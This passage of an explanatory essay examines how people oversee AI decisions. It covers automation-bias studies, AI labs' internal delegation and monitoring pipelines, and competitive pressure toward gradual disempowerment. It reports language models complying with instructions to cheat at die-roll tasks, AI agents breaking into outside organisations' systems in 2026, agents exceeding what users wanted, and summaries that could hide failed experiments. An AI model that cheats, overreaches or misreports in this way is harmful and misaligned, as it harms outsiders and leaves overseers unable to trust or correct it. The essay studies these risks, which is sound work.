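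Accepting the AI's choice did no visible harm in any one round, because the candidates were equally good. Each participant also saw only two rounds with a biased AI, which made a pattern hard to notice. An employer who approves hires one at a time would have the same difficulty. Somebody has to compare the results of hundreds of decisions to find this kind of error, even if people review each one carefully.

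### AI presented as an employee

What a company calls its AI may affect how well people check it. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance for *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a preliminary draft. Of these, 23% said their company listed AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart.

In the experiment that followed, 813 managers had 20 minutes to review five job descriptions or budget documents that contained deliberate errors. One group read that its members had drafted the documents with an AI tool. Another read that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee under their supervision, and a third that it was Alex, a human employee. All groups reviewed the same documents.

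Across all managers, the description made no significant difference to how well they checked, but it did among those whose companies already listed AI agents on a chart. These managers caught 37% of the errors when they believed a tool had drafted the documents, and about 30% when they believed an AI employee had. A combined score that also penalises false alarms was 16% lower in the AI employee case. Managers also assigned about nine percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves and about eight points more to the AI. They did not check worse when they believed a human employee had drafted the documents.

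This result needs to be replicated. If the group made up about a quarter of the managers, as in the survey, only about 60 of its members saw each description. Companies that list AI agents also tend to be larger and more enthusiastic about AI, although Wiles and colleagues found no sign that these differences explained the result.

Managers in this group asked for a second reviewer more often when the author was an AI employee (72% compared with 50%). Asking earned them a bonus if they had caught less than half of the errors and a penalty if they had caught more, so asking was the right choice for a typical manager. But even two typical managers would together catch only about half of the errors, or fewer if they tended to miss the same ones.

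The low catch rate under every description is probably more worrying than the effect of the label. These managers regularly reviewed other people's work, and every document contained at least one error. They still missed more than half of the errors, though the time limit must have contributed. In a real job with one error in 500 documents, they would have much less reason to keep looking.

### Checking the work of AI agents

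People can miss errors even when they are paying attention. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people oversaw AI agents. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Sometimes they produced useful evidence but misread it. Their ability to find defects varied a lot between tasks, but their confidence stayed the same.

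For example, a programmer might ask an agent for code that calculates a customer's discount. She tries it on three ordinary orders, gets the right answers and approves it. The code fails only when a customer returns part of an order, which she didn't test. She has done some checking and has a reason to be confident, so telling her to pay attention would not help unless she also knew which test could prove her wrong.

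Better displays have had mixed results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of an agent that operates a computer to answer questions. The usual display is a long list of the agent's steps with summaries, and people using it missed small errors with large effects. With a new display that showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. Faster checking is useful to an employer, but the extra confidence could make a reviewer too quick to approve.

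*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing only its output, so they need to supervise it while it works. Supervision during the work would help with an agent that deletes the wrong files, since a review afterwards comes too late. But people would also have to watch a system that rarely fails, which is the job Bainbridge considered unsuitable for them.

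An organisation may not find out that its reviewers have stopped checking. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a record of approvals and rejections doesn't show whether an approval was careful or automatic. An approval rate of 99% could mean that the agent is excellent or that nobody opens its work.

It is also unclear how well these results carry over to ordinary workplaces. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks, while research on how people oversee AI in their real work is only beginning. Participants know they are being studied and may suspect there is an error to find, which should make them more careful than usual. On the other hand, they risk less than a manager who could lose her job over a mistake.

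### Delegation that makes cheating easier

Some people have a reason not to look closely. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues describe 13 experiments on this with more than 8,000 participants. In several of them, participants reported the results of die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. An honest person reports 3.5 on average, so someone who always reports a six earns 71% more.

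About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Among those who had a machine report for them, about 75% were honest if they had to give it explicit rules, and between 12% and 16% were honest if they only had to choose a goal on a scale from maximum accuracy to maximum profit.

Someone who writes rules for the machine has to spell out the lie, for example by telling it to report a six when the die shows a one. Choosing "maximise profit" earns her the same money without asking for a false report, and she can tell herself that she only set a goal and the machine worked out the rest.

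Participants also gave instructions in ordinary language, either to other people or to language models. The models were far more likely than the humans to carry out instructions to cheat as much as possible, though participants did not always ask the models to cheat more. Adding rules against dishonesty made the models comply less often but usually did not stop them completely. A message that explicitly banned cheating in the task at hand worked best.

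This differs from inattention because the person in charge benefits from what the machine does wrong. The clerk who overlooks a bad order would want to know about it, but a claims director who tells an AI agent to cut payments by 10% without asking how may prefer not to know that it is rejecting valid claims. A clearer display or a shorter list of cases won't make him check. Someone who doesn't share in the savings has to check the agent's work, and its instructions have to include limits on what it may do.

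The stakes in these experiments were small and the cheating had no obvious victim, so the percentages should not be applied to executives, who can lose their jobs or go to prison. But executives give most of their instructions as goals, and the experiments suggest that instructing this way makes dishonesty easier, even for people who would not lie themselves.

### How often people hand their own decisions to a chatbot

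Outside the laboratory, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The team had a language model rate whether each conversation could lead the user to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that didn't reflect their values.

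Severe cases were rare. Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations involved a severe handover of moral judgement, in which the user systematically left questions of right and wrong to the AI. Severe handovers of action, in which the user let the AI make many decisions in different parts of their life, occurred at a rate in the same range. The most common severe problem, a risk of false beliefs, occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations.

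Moderate cases, in which the user regularly delegates significant but separate decisions, were more common. Sharma and colleagues analysed 13,172 conversations with a moderate or severe handover of action, which is about 0.9% of the 1.5 million if they all came from that set. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of one of the three kinds, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Some users asked for the exact words to send to a partner and sent them unchanged. A few came back with regrets such as "it wasn't me".

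In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were well below average when the conversation showed, often through the user's expressed regret, that he had judged or acted against his own values. But users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. A manager's satisfaction with an AI adviser is therefore weak evidence that its advice is good, at least until she sees the results.

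The people studied were consumers rather than managers, and the researchers stress that taking advice is often sensible. The severity ratings are also approximate. The model's rating was within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and rating a mild case as moderate counts as a success.

### When people refuse good advice instead

People sometimes trust automated advice too little, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) called algorithm aversion. In their experiments, people had to make forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and could earn money by relying on either a human forecast or a statistical model. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, including some wrong ones, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the human.

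Whether someone refuses advice or trusts it too much seems to depend partly on whether she sees its errors. Dietvorst and colleagues showed people how far off each forecast was, but a purchasing manager may never learn that a supplier she didn't consider was cheaper. She could therefore rely too heavily on an AI for years, then abandon it after one embarrassing failure, even if its error rate never changed.

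People are also more willing to use a model's output when they can change it. In a later experiment by the same three researchers, published in 2018, about a third of participants chose to use a model's forecasts when they had to accept them unchanged, compared with about three quarters when they could adjust them slightly. Managers may therefore be more willing to accept an AI's decisions if they have an "edit" button, even if they hardly ever use it.

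Trust also depends on the type of task. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) found that people trust algorithms less with tasks that seem subjective, such as recommending a date, than with those that seem objective. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people making numerical estimates gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. People who distrust a chatbot on relationship questions are unlikely to ask it, so the Claude users who did ask don't contradict the finding about subjective tasks.

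Accountability can make people check AI output more or less, depending on which mistakes an organisation punishes. A nurse who always has to explain overriding a model's discharge date, but never has to explain following it, will tend to follow it, as the families suing UnitedHealth say its staff did. She has more reason to check the date if she has to explain every bad outcome.

### Which remedies have a measured effect

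An organisation can plant errors in the work that people review. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. If an AI makes one error in 500 orders and the company adds ten false orders, the clerk checking them meets an error about once in 46 orders. The company can also estimate what share of errors she catches, at least for errors like the planted ones. If she finds six of the ten, the share is about 60%. Someone must remove the four she missed before they reach a supplier.

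Research supports the idea that exposing people to the problems they need to catch improves their checking, although most of the evidence comes from tasks other than checking AI output. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find rare ones afterwards. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) showed some participants failures of an automated aid during training. These participants later checked its advice more thoroughly, but they were still at risk of following a wrong recommendation. The experiment had only 24 participants, too few to estimate the size of the effect reliably.

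Another remedy is to make reviewers reach their own judgement before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two similar designs in an experiment with 199 people, and found that they reduced overreliance more than explanations of the AI's advice did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that chose its software by user satisfaction would probably reject those designs. Independent judgement also uses up much of the time the AI was supposed to save, so it makes more sense for large decisions or a random sample of small ones.

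A milder intervention in the hiring experiment was to have participants take a test of their unconscious associations between race and status before they chose. This made them 13% more likely to select candidates who didn't fit the stereotypes, but it does not show that they questioned the AI's advice more in general.

Giving each reviewer fewer items should help, but the evidence is less direct. In a 1993 flight-simulator experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people steer and manage fuel while an automated system watched for faults. When the system's reliability stayed constant, whether high or low, people noticed only about a third of the faults it missed. When its reliability kept changing, they noticed about four fifths. When watching for faults was their only task, they did well whether or not the reliability changed. This suggests that reviewers would benefit from time with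 no other duties, as well as a shorter list.

The argument for personal liability is similar. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people relied less blindly on an automated aid if they expected to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. But explaining oneself to a researcher is much milder than legal liability, and lawyers who were personally responsible for their briefs still cited fake cases in them. Holding a reviewer liable is also unfair, and probably ineffective, if her manager requires her to approve 300 orders a day.

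Planting errors looks like the best place to start, because it measures the catch rate as well as raising it. An employer who knows that the rate is 40% can try another remedy and see whether the rate improves. These measures would do little about the claims director who profits from the errors, unless somebody outside his department ran the test.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include many that employers use to hire or manage people, and some that banks and public agencies use to decide on credit and benefits. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that its overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary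 competence, training and authority.

Article 14 also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right that training and instructions don't prevent the bias, awareness alone will do little to reduce it. The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. In most cases, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement is closer to the independent judgement that worked in experiments.

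The article does not set a minimum catch rate or require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch. A company could give its overseers a manual, a training course and a stop button and still not know whether they catch any errors. Planting errors would be a simple way to show a regulator that the oversight works.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect that July postponed them. They will apply to uses such as hiring and credit from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. Until then, a European employer whose staff approve every AI decision without reading it faces more legal risk from the GDPR's rule on automated decisions than from Article 14.

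## How AI companies delegate their own engineering and research

Anthropic and OpenAI have both handed AI agents a large part of their own engineering and a growing part of their research. The staff of AI companies are better placed than any purchasing manager to know how often AI systems fail. They test the systems before release, can read each step an agent took, and have colleagues who study why people stop checking AI systems' work. If ignorance were the main reason organisations delegate too much, these companies should be among the most cautious.

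### Who writes and reads the code at Anthropic

According to Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released an early version of its coding agent, Claude Code.

Anthropic counts the lines of production code that its records can trace to Claude. The true share may be higher, because the records have gaps and ordinary code-generating software wrote some of the other lines. In October 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already claimed that AI wrote about 90% of the code on most teams, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed that figure. Anthropic now says its leaders' estimates include scripts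 and experimental code, which the count of production code leaves out.

Neither figure measures authority, because an engineer who tells Claude what to build, reads the result and merges it still controls the decision. But in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Someone who spent an hour a day reading code in 2024 would need a full working day to read eight times as much with the same care. Anthropic acknowledges that human review has become a bottleneck.

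The company has responded by having Claude review code as well, and an automated reviewer now reads proposed changes before they can be merged. Anthropic tested the reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The company's engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer is an improvement if people keep reviewing as before. But if engineers read less because Claude has already looked, the overall share of bugs caught could fall.

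Anthropic also reports that its staff correct Claude or take over from it less often than they did a year ago. It treats this as evidence that the code works, but less checking would produce the same trend. Its measure of Claude's success rate has a similar weakness. Another copy of Claude counts a session as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections, so an error that nobody noticed could count as a success. On the most open-ended tasks, the rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Unnoticed errors could explain part of that rise but are unlikely to explain all of it.

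Some of the gains are hard to dispute. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error to a thousandth of its former rate. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic presents this as work that would not have happened otherwise, so the gain was fewer errors rather than four years' saved salary.

One employee told colleagues that on bad days, when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". An engineer in that position still has the formal authority to reject Claude's work, but has lost much of the knowledge needed to decide when to do so.

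### The share of research that Claude "leads"

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index alongside figures on the oversight of agents and the use of computing power. The research group Epoch AI devised the index's six levels, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the most relevant ones. At level 0, AI has no part in the work. At level 3, it can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, where Anthropic says that Claude "leads", it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, AI finds the problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without human involvement.

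Claude led 26% of the measured work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

The levels describe who does the work, not who may commit the company to something. Suppose a researcher asks Claude to find out why a training run keeps crashing, and Claude finds the cause and writes a fix. This could count as level 4 whether she studies the fix before using it or accepts it unread. In the terms of the towel example, Claude would be proposing in the first case and, in practice, deciding in the second.

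Anthropic's own models made the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. The company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. If the models always rated too high, the February figure would have been inflated too, so that bias alone can't easily explain a rise from under 1% to 26%. A change in how staff write about their work could explain some of the rise. Outsiders could test the ratings by having people grade a random sample of the same records.

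In August, about 30,000 agents were working on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time. A monitoring program checks each action before it runs. That month it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked more than 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second program reads records of the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reach a person.

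Business Today adds that the second program flags one or two records in every thousand. The agents must therefore produce between 50 and 100 million records a week. People see roughly one in every one to two million of these through this channel. No staff could read them all, so some kind of filter is unavoidable. But if the programs fail to recognise a kind of misbehaviour, people won't find it among the 50 cases, however carefully they read.

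### Who chooses the next experiment

Anthropic says that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals. In one project, the company gave agents an open question in AI safety, whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Researchers measured the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and what the strong model could achieve with correct answers, then scored each attempt by how much of that gap it closed. Two people closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

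Anthropic ran a second test on smaller choices. It took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time.

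These results don't justify leaving such choices to Claude. If researchers choose well four times out of five, Claude's suggestion would be better in about 29% of all cases (0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 64%). Claude could still be useful as a second opinion when a researcher suspects she has chosen badly.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

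OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to expand, pause or release a system. Its figures on agent use support part of this. Researchers mostly used agents for code, technical help and monitoring experiments, while high-level planning made up a tiny share of the agents' output. In the six months to July, people also stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

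But people can set the priorities and still lose some control over the results. By mid-August, agents in the research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. A researcher who runs several at once may read only their summaries of the experiments. If an agent leaves out a failed experiment or misreads a result, she can choose the wrong idea even though she is free to choose either. Park expects a system to gain this kind of control by preparing the options.

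Colleagues also varied greatly in how much they delegated. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, while one in ten used more than $7,000 worth. Fortune (2026) observes that a few people seem comfortable running many agents and most use them more hesitantly. Some of the difference must come from their jobs, since OpenAI's "researchers" include managers and people who maintain equipment. Even so, OpenAI's staff all have access to the same expertise and have not agreed on how much to delegate.

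### Approving every action or watching and interrupting

Anthropic has published more detail about how its customers supervise Claude Code, which by default asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. In March 2026 the company reported that users approved 93% of these requests, but this figure doesn't show how carefully they reviewed them. Anthropic also found that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so many of them must have clicked "approve" thousands of times.

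Users can turn off the agent's requests for approval. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic reported that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next. Over three months, the longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks growing trust was part of the reason.

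Anthropic sees this as a change in how people supervise. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong, instead of approving each step. This can be the better method, because each action may look fine on its own. A user who watches the program take shape may notice after 60 actions that the agent has misunderstood what she wants.

However, interrupting an agent only works on mistakes that take time to unfold. An agent can delete a folder of customer records before anyone reads what it is doing. The user also has to be watching, and one who turns off the requests to answer her email is not supervising the agent.

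The higher rate of interruptions suggests that many experienced users do pay attention, but it could also be because they give the agent harder tasks, on which it goes wrong more often. People who found the agent frustrating may also have given up early, so the experienced users could have been different from the start. The figures also leave out problems that nobody noticed. To tell neglect from good supervision, Anthropic would have to measure what share of errors users catch under both methods, for example by planting errors in the work of volunteers.

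Anthropic now offers a third method for users who tire of approval requests, in which another AI decides which actions may go ahead. Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. The sample is small, so that rate is uncertain, but Anthropic did at least measure it. An engineer could reasonably prefer this method to approving requests when she is tired, if the changes are easy to undo, and still approve actions such as deleting data or sending money herself.

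### What the companies took back in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Both then restricted what their agents could do, which somewhat hindered their own research.

On 20 July OpenAI shut down the service in which its agents ran during training, and later restored it with many more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Some of the other work resumed under stronger controls, and some remained paused.

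On 7 August OpenAI restricted Astra, its most capable model, to more secure environments because early tests suggested that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power researchers used for this kind of training on Astra and similar models fell by 59%. But their use of other models rose by 17%, which offset about 85% of the decline, so the total amount of such training barely fell. OpenAI thinks that researchers moved some of their work to models without the new restrictions.

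OpenAI went further in September after more incidents. The Press Trust of India reported that the company would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and their use with tools. Because coding agents work through tools, many of OpenAI's engineers would also lose access to the strongest models. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

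Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It still delegated ordinary research that month, with Claude leading 26% of the measured work.

### What outsiders can now check

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company. They would have similar access to its own risk assessment teams, verify its safety practices and report incidents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Such evaluators could become the strongest check on either company because they would not have to wait for an accident to become public, though their value will depend on what they are free to publish.

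METR's evaluators studied internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could easily be as low as 1.3 times or as high as three. They attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Staff told them that the speed-up from AI came mainly from assistance and that little of the work was fully autonomous.

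METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company had the right to remove confidential information from the public report. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that publishing the evidence would have shown other developers how to go faster. In his statement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepts that the removals make METR's work harder to check. He also says that this assessment was separate from the plan to place evaluators inside the company.

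Even without the missing evidence, the report is a useful correction to what employees believe about how much AI speeds them up. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model made them as much as 12 times faster. METR considers such answers very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same factor. In an earlier, more careful poll of 130 employees in March, the median answer was about four times as much output, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. People who build AI can apparently overestimate how much it helps them, much as the programmers in METR's first trial did.

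In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that a risk report by Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research and relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, is more favourable. In it, METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading the new findings, saying that Anthropic appears to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

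Like the purchasing manager, a company that decides for itself whether it has crossed such a line gains from continuing, while others bear part of the risk. McCandlish has promised a report on where Anthropic stands relative to its own rules.

OpenAI has also become more open about its progress. Its *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November, gives internal figures on how well successive models predict text and proposes the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. Sharing this measure would help outsiders compare how fast companies are moving, but it would not show how many decisions the companies leave to AI.

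### An AI chief executive, in principle

In an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen released in November 2025, Altman said he would be ashamed if OpenAI were not the first big company with an AI chief executive. He thought AI could largely run one of the company's divisions within a few years, and suggested the public might take longer to accept an AI in the top job than the AI would take to become good at it.

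OpenAI has not come close to this. It delegates coding and experiments, but there is no sign in its planning data that agents decide what the company works on. Tokenfeed, a satirical site that mocks the company, quotes Altman and Jakub Pachocki, who leads OpenAI's research, as writing that "a key long-term role for people" will be "deciding what is worth doing". The quotation agrees with what OpenAI says about its own research. That role for people is hard to reconcile with an AI chief executive, whose main task would be to decide what is worth doing.

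Anthropic gives a different reason for leaving such choices to people, which is that Claude is not yet good enough at them. It suggests in its essay that AI may acquire research judgement in time, as it has acquired other abilities it once lacked. If that is the only reason, the division of work will change once Claude tests well enough. Altman and Pachocki seem to propose that people keep the role even when an AI would do it better. For that, the company will need a rule that it follows even when breaking it would save time.

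An AI company's conduct can differ widely from its leader's wishes. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down. METR estimates that Anthropic was then improving its models at about twice its earlier pace. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down if its rivals verifiably did so.

Expertise did not stop either company from delegating on a large scale. It may even have encouraged delegation, because people who understand agents can get more work out of them, and because the companies saved time while other organisations suffered the break-ins. Both companies took back some authority once the damage was public. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra in August show that test results can also lead a company to do this, at least when they point to a danger as obvious as hacking. Slower harms,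 such as code that no employee understands any more, have not led to a comparable pause.

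## The argument that competition forces organisations to hand over control

Anthropic says it would expect to slow down if its rivals verifiably did the same. A company in that position may fully understand the risks of relying on AI and carry on because stopping alone would leave it behind. Some researchers expect competitive pressure to make most organisations hand control to AI systems, including those whose leaders would rather keep it.

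For example, suppose two hotels on the same street use AI to price their rooms. At the first, the AI changes prices every few minutes. At the second, it proposes prices that the manager approves each morning. One afternoon, a band announces an extra concert nearby. The first hotel raises its prices within minutes, while the second sells its last forty rooms at the old price. If this happens often enough, the second hotel's owner will let the AI set prices too, even if the manager has never approved a bad price.

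The argument rests on four premises:

1. AI systems make some decisions faster or better than people, judged by results that companies measure, such as profit or delivery time.
2. Some competitors let AI make those decisions.
3. Human review then becomes the main delay, so companies that keep it lose business.
4. As companies reorganise around AI, going back to human decisions costs more and more.

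Nobody has to make a mistake for this to happen. The hotel's owner can know the AI's error rate precisely, and her manager can check every price carefully, though those checks slow them down. The purchasing manager in the towel example would have changed her mind if somebody had corrected all three of her beliefs, but better information won't change the owner's mind if she is right that she would lose more by refusing. The owner also doesn't gain at the hotel's expense, unlike a manager who delegates to earn a bonus.

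### From writing emails to running departments

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper mostly about national security, expects competitors to outpace anyone who refuses to let AI guide decisions. In its scenario, companies start by using AI for emails and administrative tasks, then let it run complex projects, supervise departments and manage supply chains too large for any person to follow. Business gets faster, so companies need more AI to keep up. Replacing human managers then seems inevitable, "not because anyone consciously aims to surrender authority", but because a company that refused would immediately be at a disadvantage.

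Eventually, they argue, people lose the skills they would need to take over again, and switching the systems off becomes as disruptive as shutting down a power grid. People lose control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money. Hendrycks and his co-authors apply the same reasoning to armed forces, since a military without AI could not match one that has it.

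*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes several other pressures that add to competition. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers must pay minimum wages and payroll taxes for people but face few such costs for AI. A company that expects AI to take over a job also has less reason to train people for it, even before the AI is good enough to do it. Fewer people can then do the job, which makes automation more likely.

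Governments face similar pressures. A state that relies on human officials and soldiers could fall behind one that doesn't. A ruler may also prefer AI systems because, if he can control them, they won't take bribes or build their own power base. Kulveit and colleagues fear that these pressures could lead to an effectively irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state.

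Companies can use their profits to influence the governments that might otherwise restrain them, as the tobacco industry did for decades. If a government taxed the profits from AI and shared them out, people would have an income, but the government would no longer depend on their work or taxes and would have less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue.

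### What has happened so far and what is a forecast

There is good evidence that AI speeds up some kinds of work, especially programming, but much less evidence that it makes better business decisions. Luna's shop has lost money, and no independent auditor has checked Skyfall's claims about Steve. In share trading, however, software has been faster than people for years. It places orders within fractions of a second, and a firm that competes on speed can't wait for a person to approve each one.

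Large companies are also adopting AI agents quickly, according to McKinsey's survey. But a company can use thousands of agents without letting any of them commit money on their own initiative, so adoption is weak evidence that companies are handing over authority. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes, and how much money AI spends without supervision. Either measure would test the argument better than another adoption survey.

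Most of the evidence that human review becomes a delay comes from software, including Anthropic's own engineering. Review also fell behind at the company that ordered its engineers to double their output, but the company had set that target itself. To show that competition forces companies to give up human review, researchers would have to find companies that kept their reviewers and lost business because of it. Hendrycks and colleagues give no such example in their account of how control erodes. Kulveit and colleagues predict that companies with strict oversight "would likely find themselves at a significant competitive disadvantage". Researchers could test this by tracking the market shares of competitors that adopt the same AI in the same year, and comparing those that keep human sign-off with those that drop it.

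The evidence on whether companies can take back control from AI systems is mixed. The study of Polish doctors suggests that skills fade, but Klarna resumed recruiting people for customer service, and OpenAI and Anthropic restricted their own agents in 2026. The claim that taking back control will become practically impossible is still a forecast.

### Two firms that would both rather keep control

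Suppose two competing firms must each choose between keeping human control and delegating to AI. The table shows one firm's yearly profit in millions of dollars, using invented figures. The same figures apply to the other firm.

| The firm's choice | Its profit if the rival keeps control | Its profit if the rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep control | 10 | 4 |
| Delegate | 14 | 7 |
| Delegate and pay a charge of 5 | 9 | 2 |

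Without the charge, the firm earns more by delegating, whether or not its rival delegates. If the rival keeps control, the firm earns 14 by delegating instead of 10, because it takes some of the rival's customers. If the rival delegates, the firm earns 7 by delegating instead of 4, because it wins those customers back. Both firms therefore delegate and earn 7 each, although each would earn 10 if neither did. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

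Now suppose that delegating harms people outside the two firms, and that the government charges each delegating firm 5 for this harm. Keeping control is then the better choice whatever the rival does. A firm that keeps control earns 10 rather than 9 if its rival also keeps control, and 4 rather than 2 if its rival delegates.

If the charge is below 3, both firms still delegate and pay it, so a modest fine might raise some money without changing either firm's decision. Between 3 and 4, one firm delegates and the other keeps control. Both keep control only if the charge is above 4.

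The case for a charge depends on the harm to outsiders, such as patients whose insurer wrongly rejects their claims. The firms' own losses don't justify one. Their combined profit falls from 20 to 14 when both delegate, but this is ordinary competition if the lost 6 goes to customers as lower prices.

The result also depends on the 14 that a firm earns by delegating alone. If that were only 9, each firm would keep control as long as it expected its rival to, and would delegate only if it expected the rival to delegate. The firms would then need reliable information about each other more than they would need a charge. Anthropic's statement about slowing down fits this version better than a prisoner's dilemma, in which a company would race ahead even if everyone else had stopped.

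### Using a system known to be dangerous

Katja Grace applies similar reasoning to human extinction in AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022). She argues that people might use an AI system even if they believed it could contribute to extinction, because most of the harm would fall on others and each user adds very little to the risk.

In one of her examples, a client can hire a human lawyer for $10,000 or an AI lawyer for $100. The client believes that such systems are gradually disempowering humanity and cares about that, but a single case makes almost no difference, so the client chooses the AI lawyer and saves $9,900. To use invented numbers, suppose each use of the AI lawyer does $30,000 of damage, spread evenly over a million people. The client then bears only three cents of the damage from that choice. If all million people choose the AI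 lawyer, each saves $9,900 but suffers $30,000 of damage.

In another example, a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that her new model is the one that threatens humanity. She values humanity's future a lot, but less than ten times as much as her career, so a 1% chance of losing that future matters less to her than losing a tenth of her career. Calling off the project would set her career back by more than a tenth, so she continues. If calling it off would end her career, she would stop only if she valued humanity's future more than a hundred times as much as her career.

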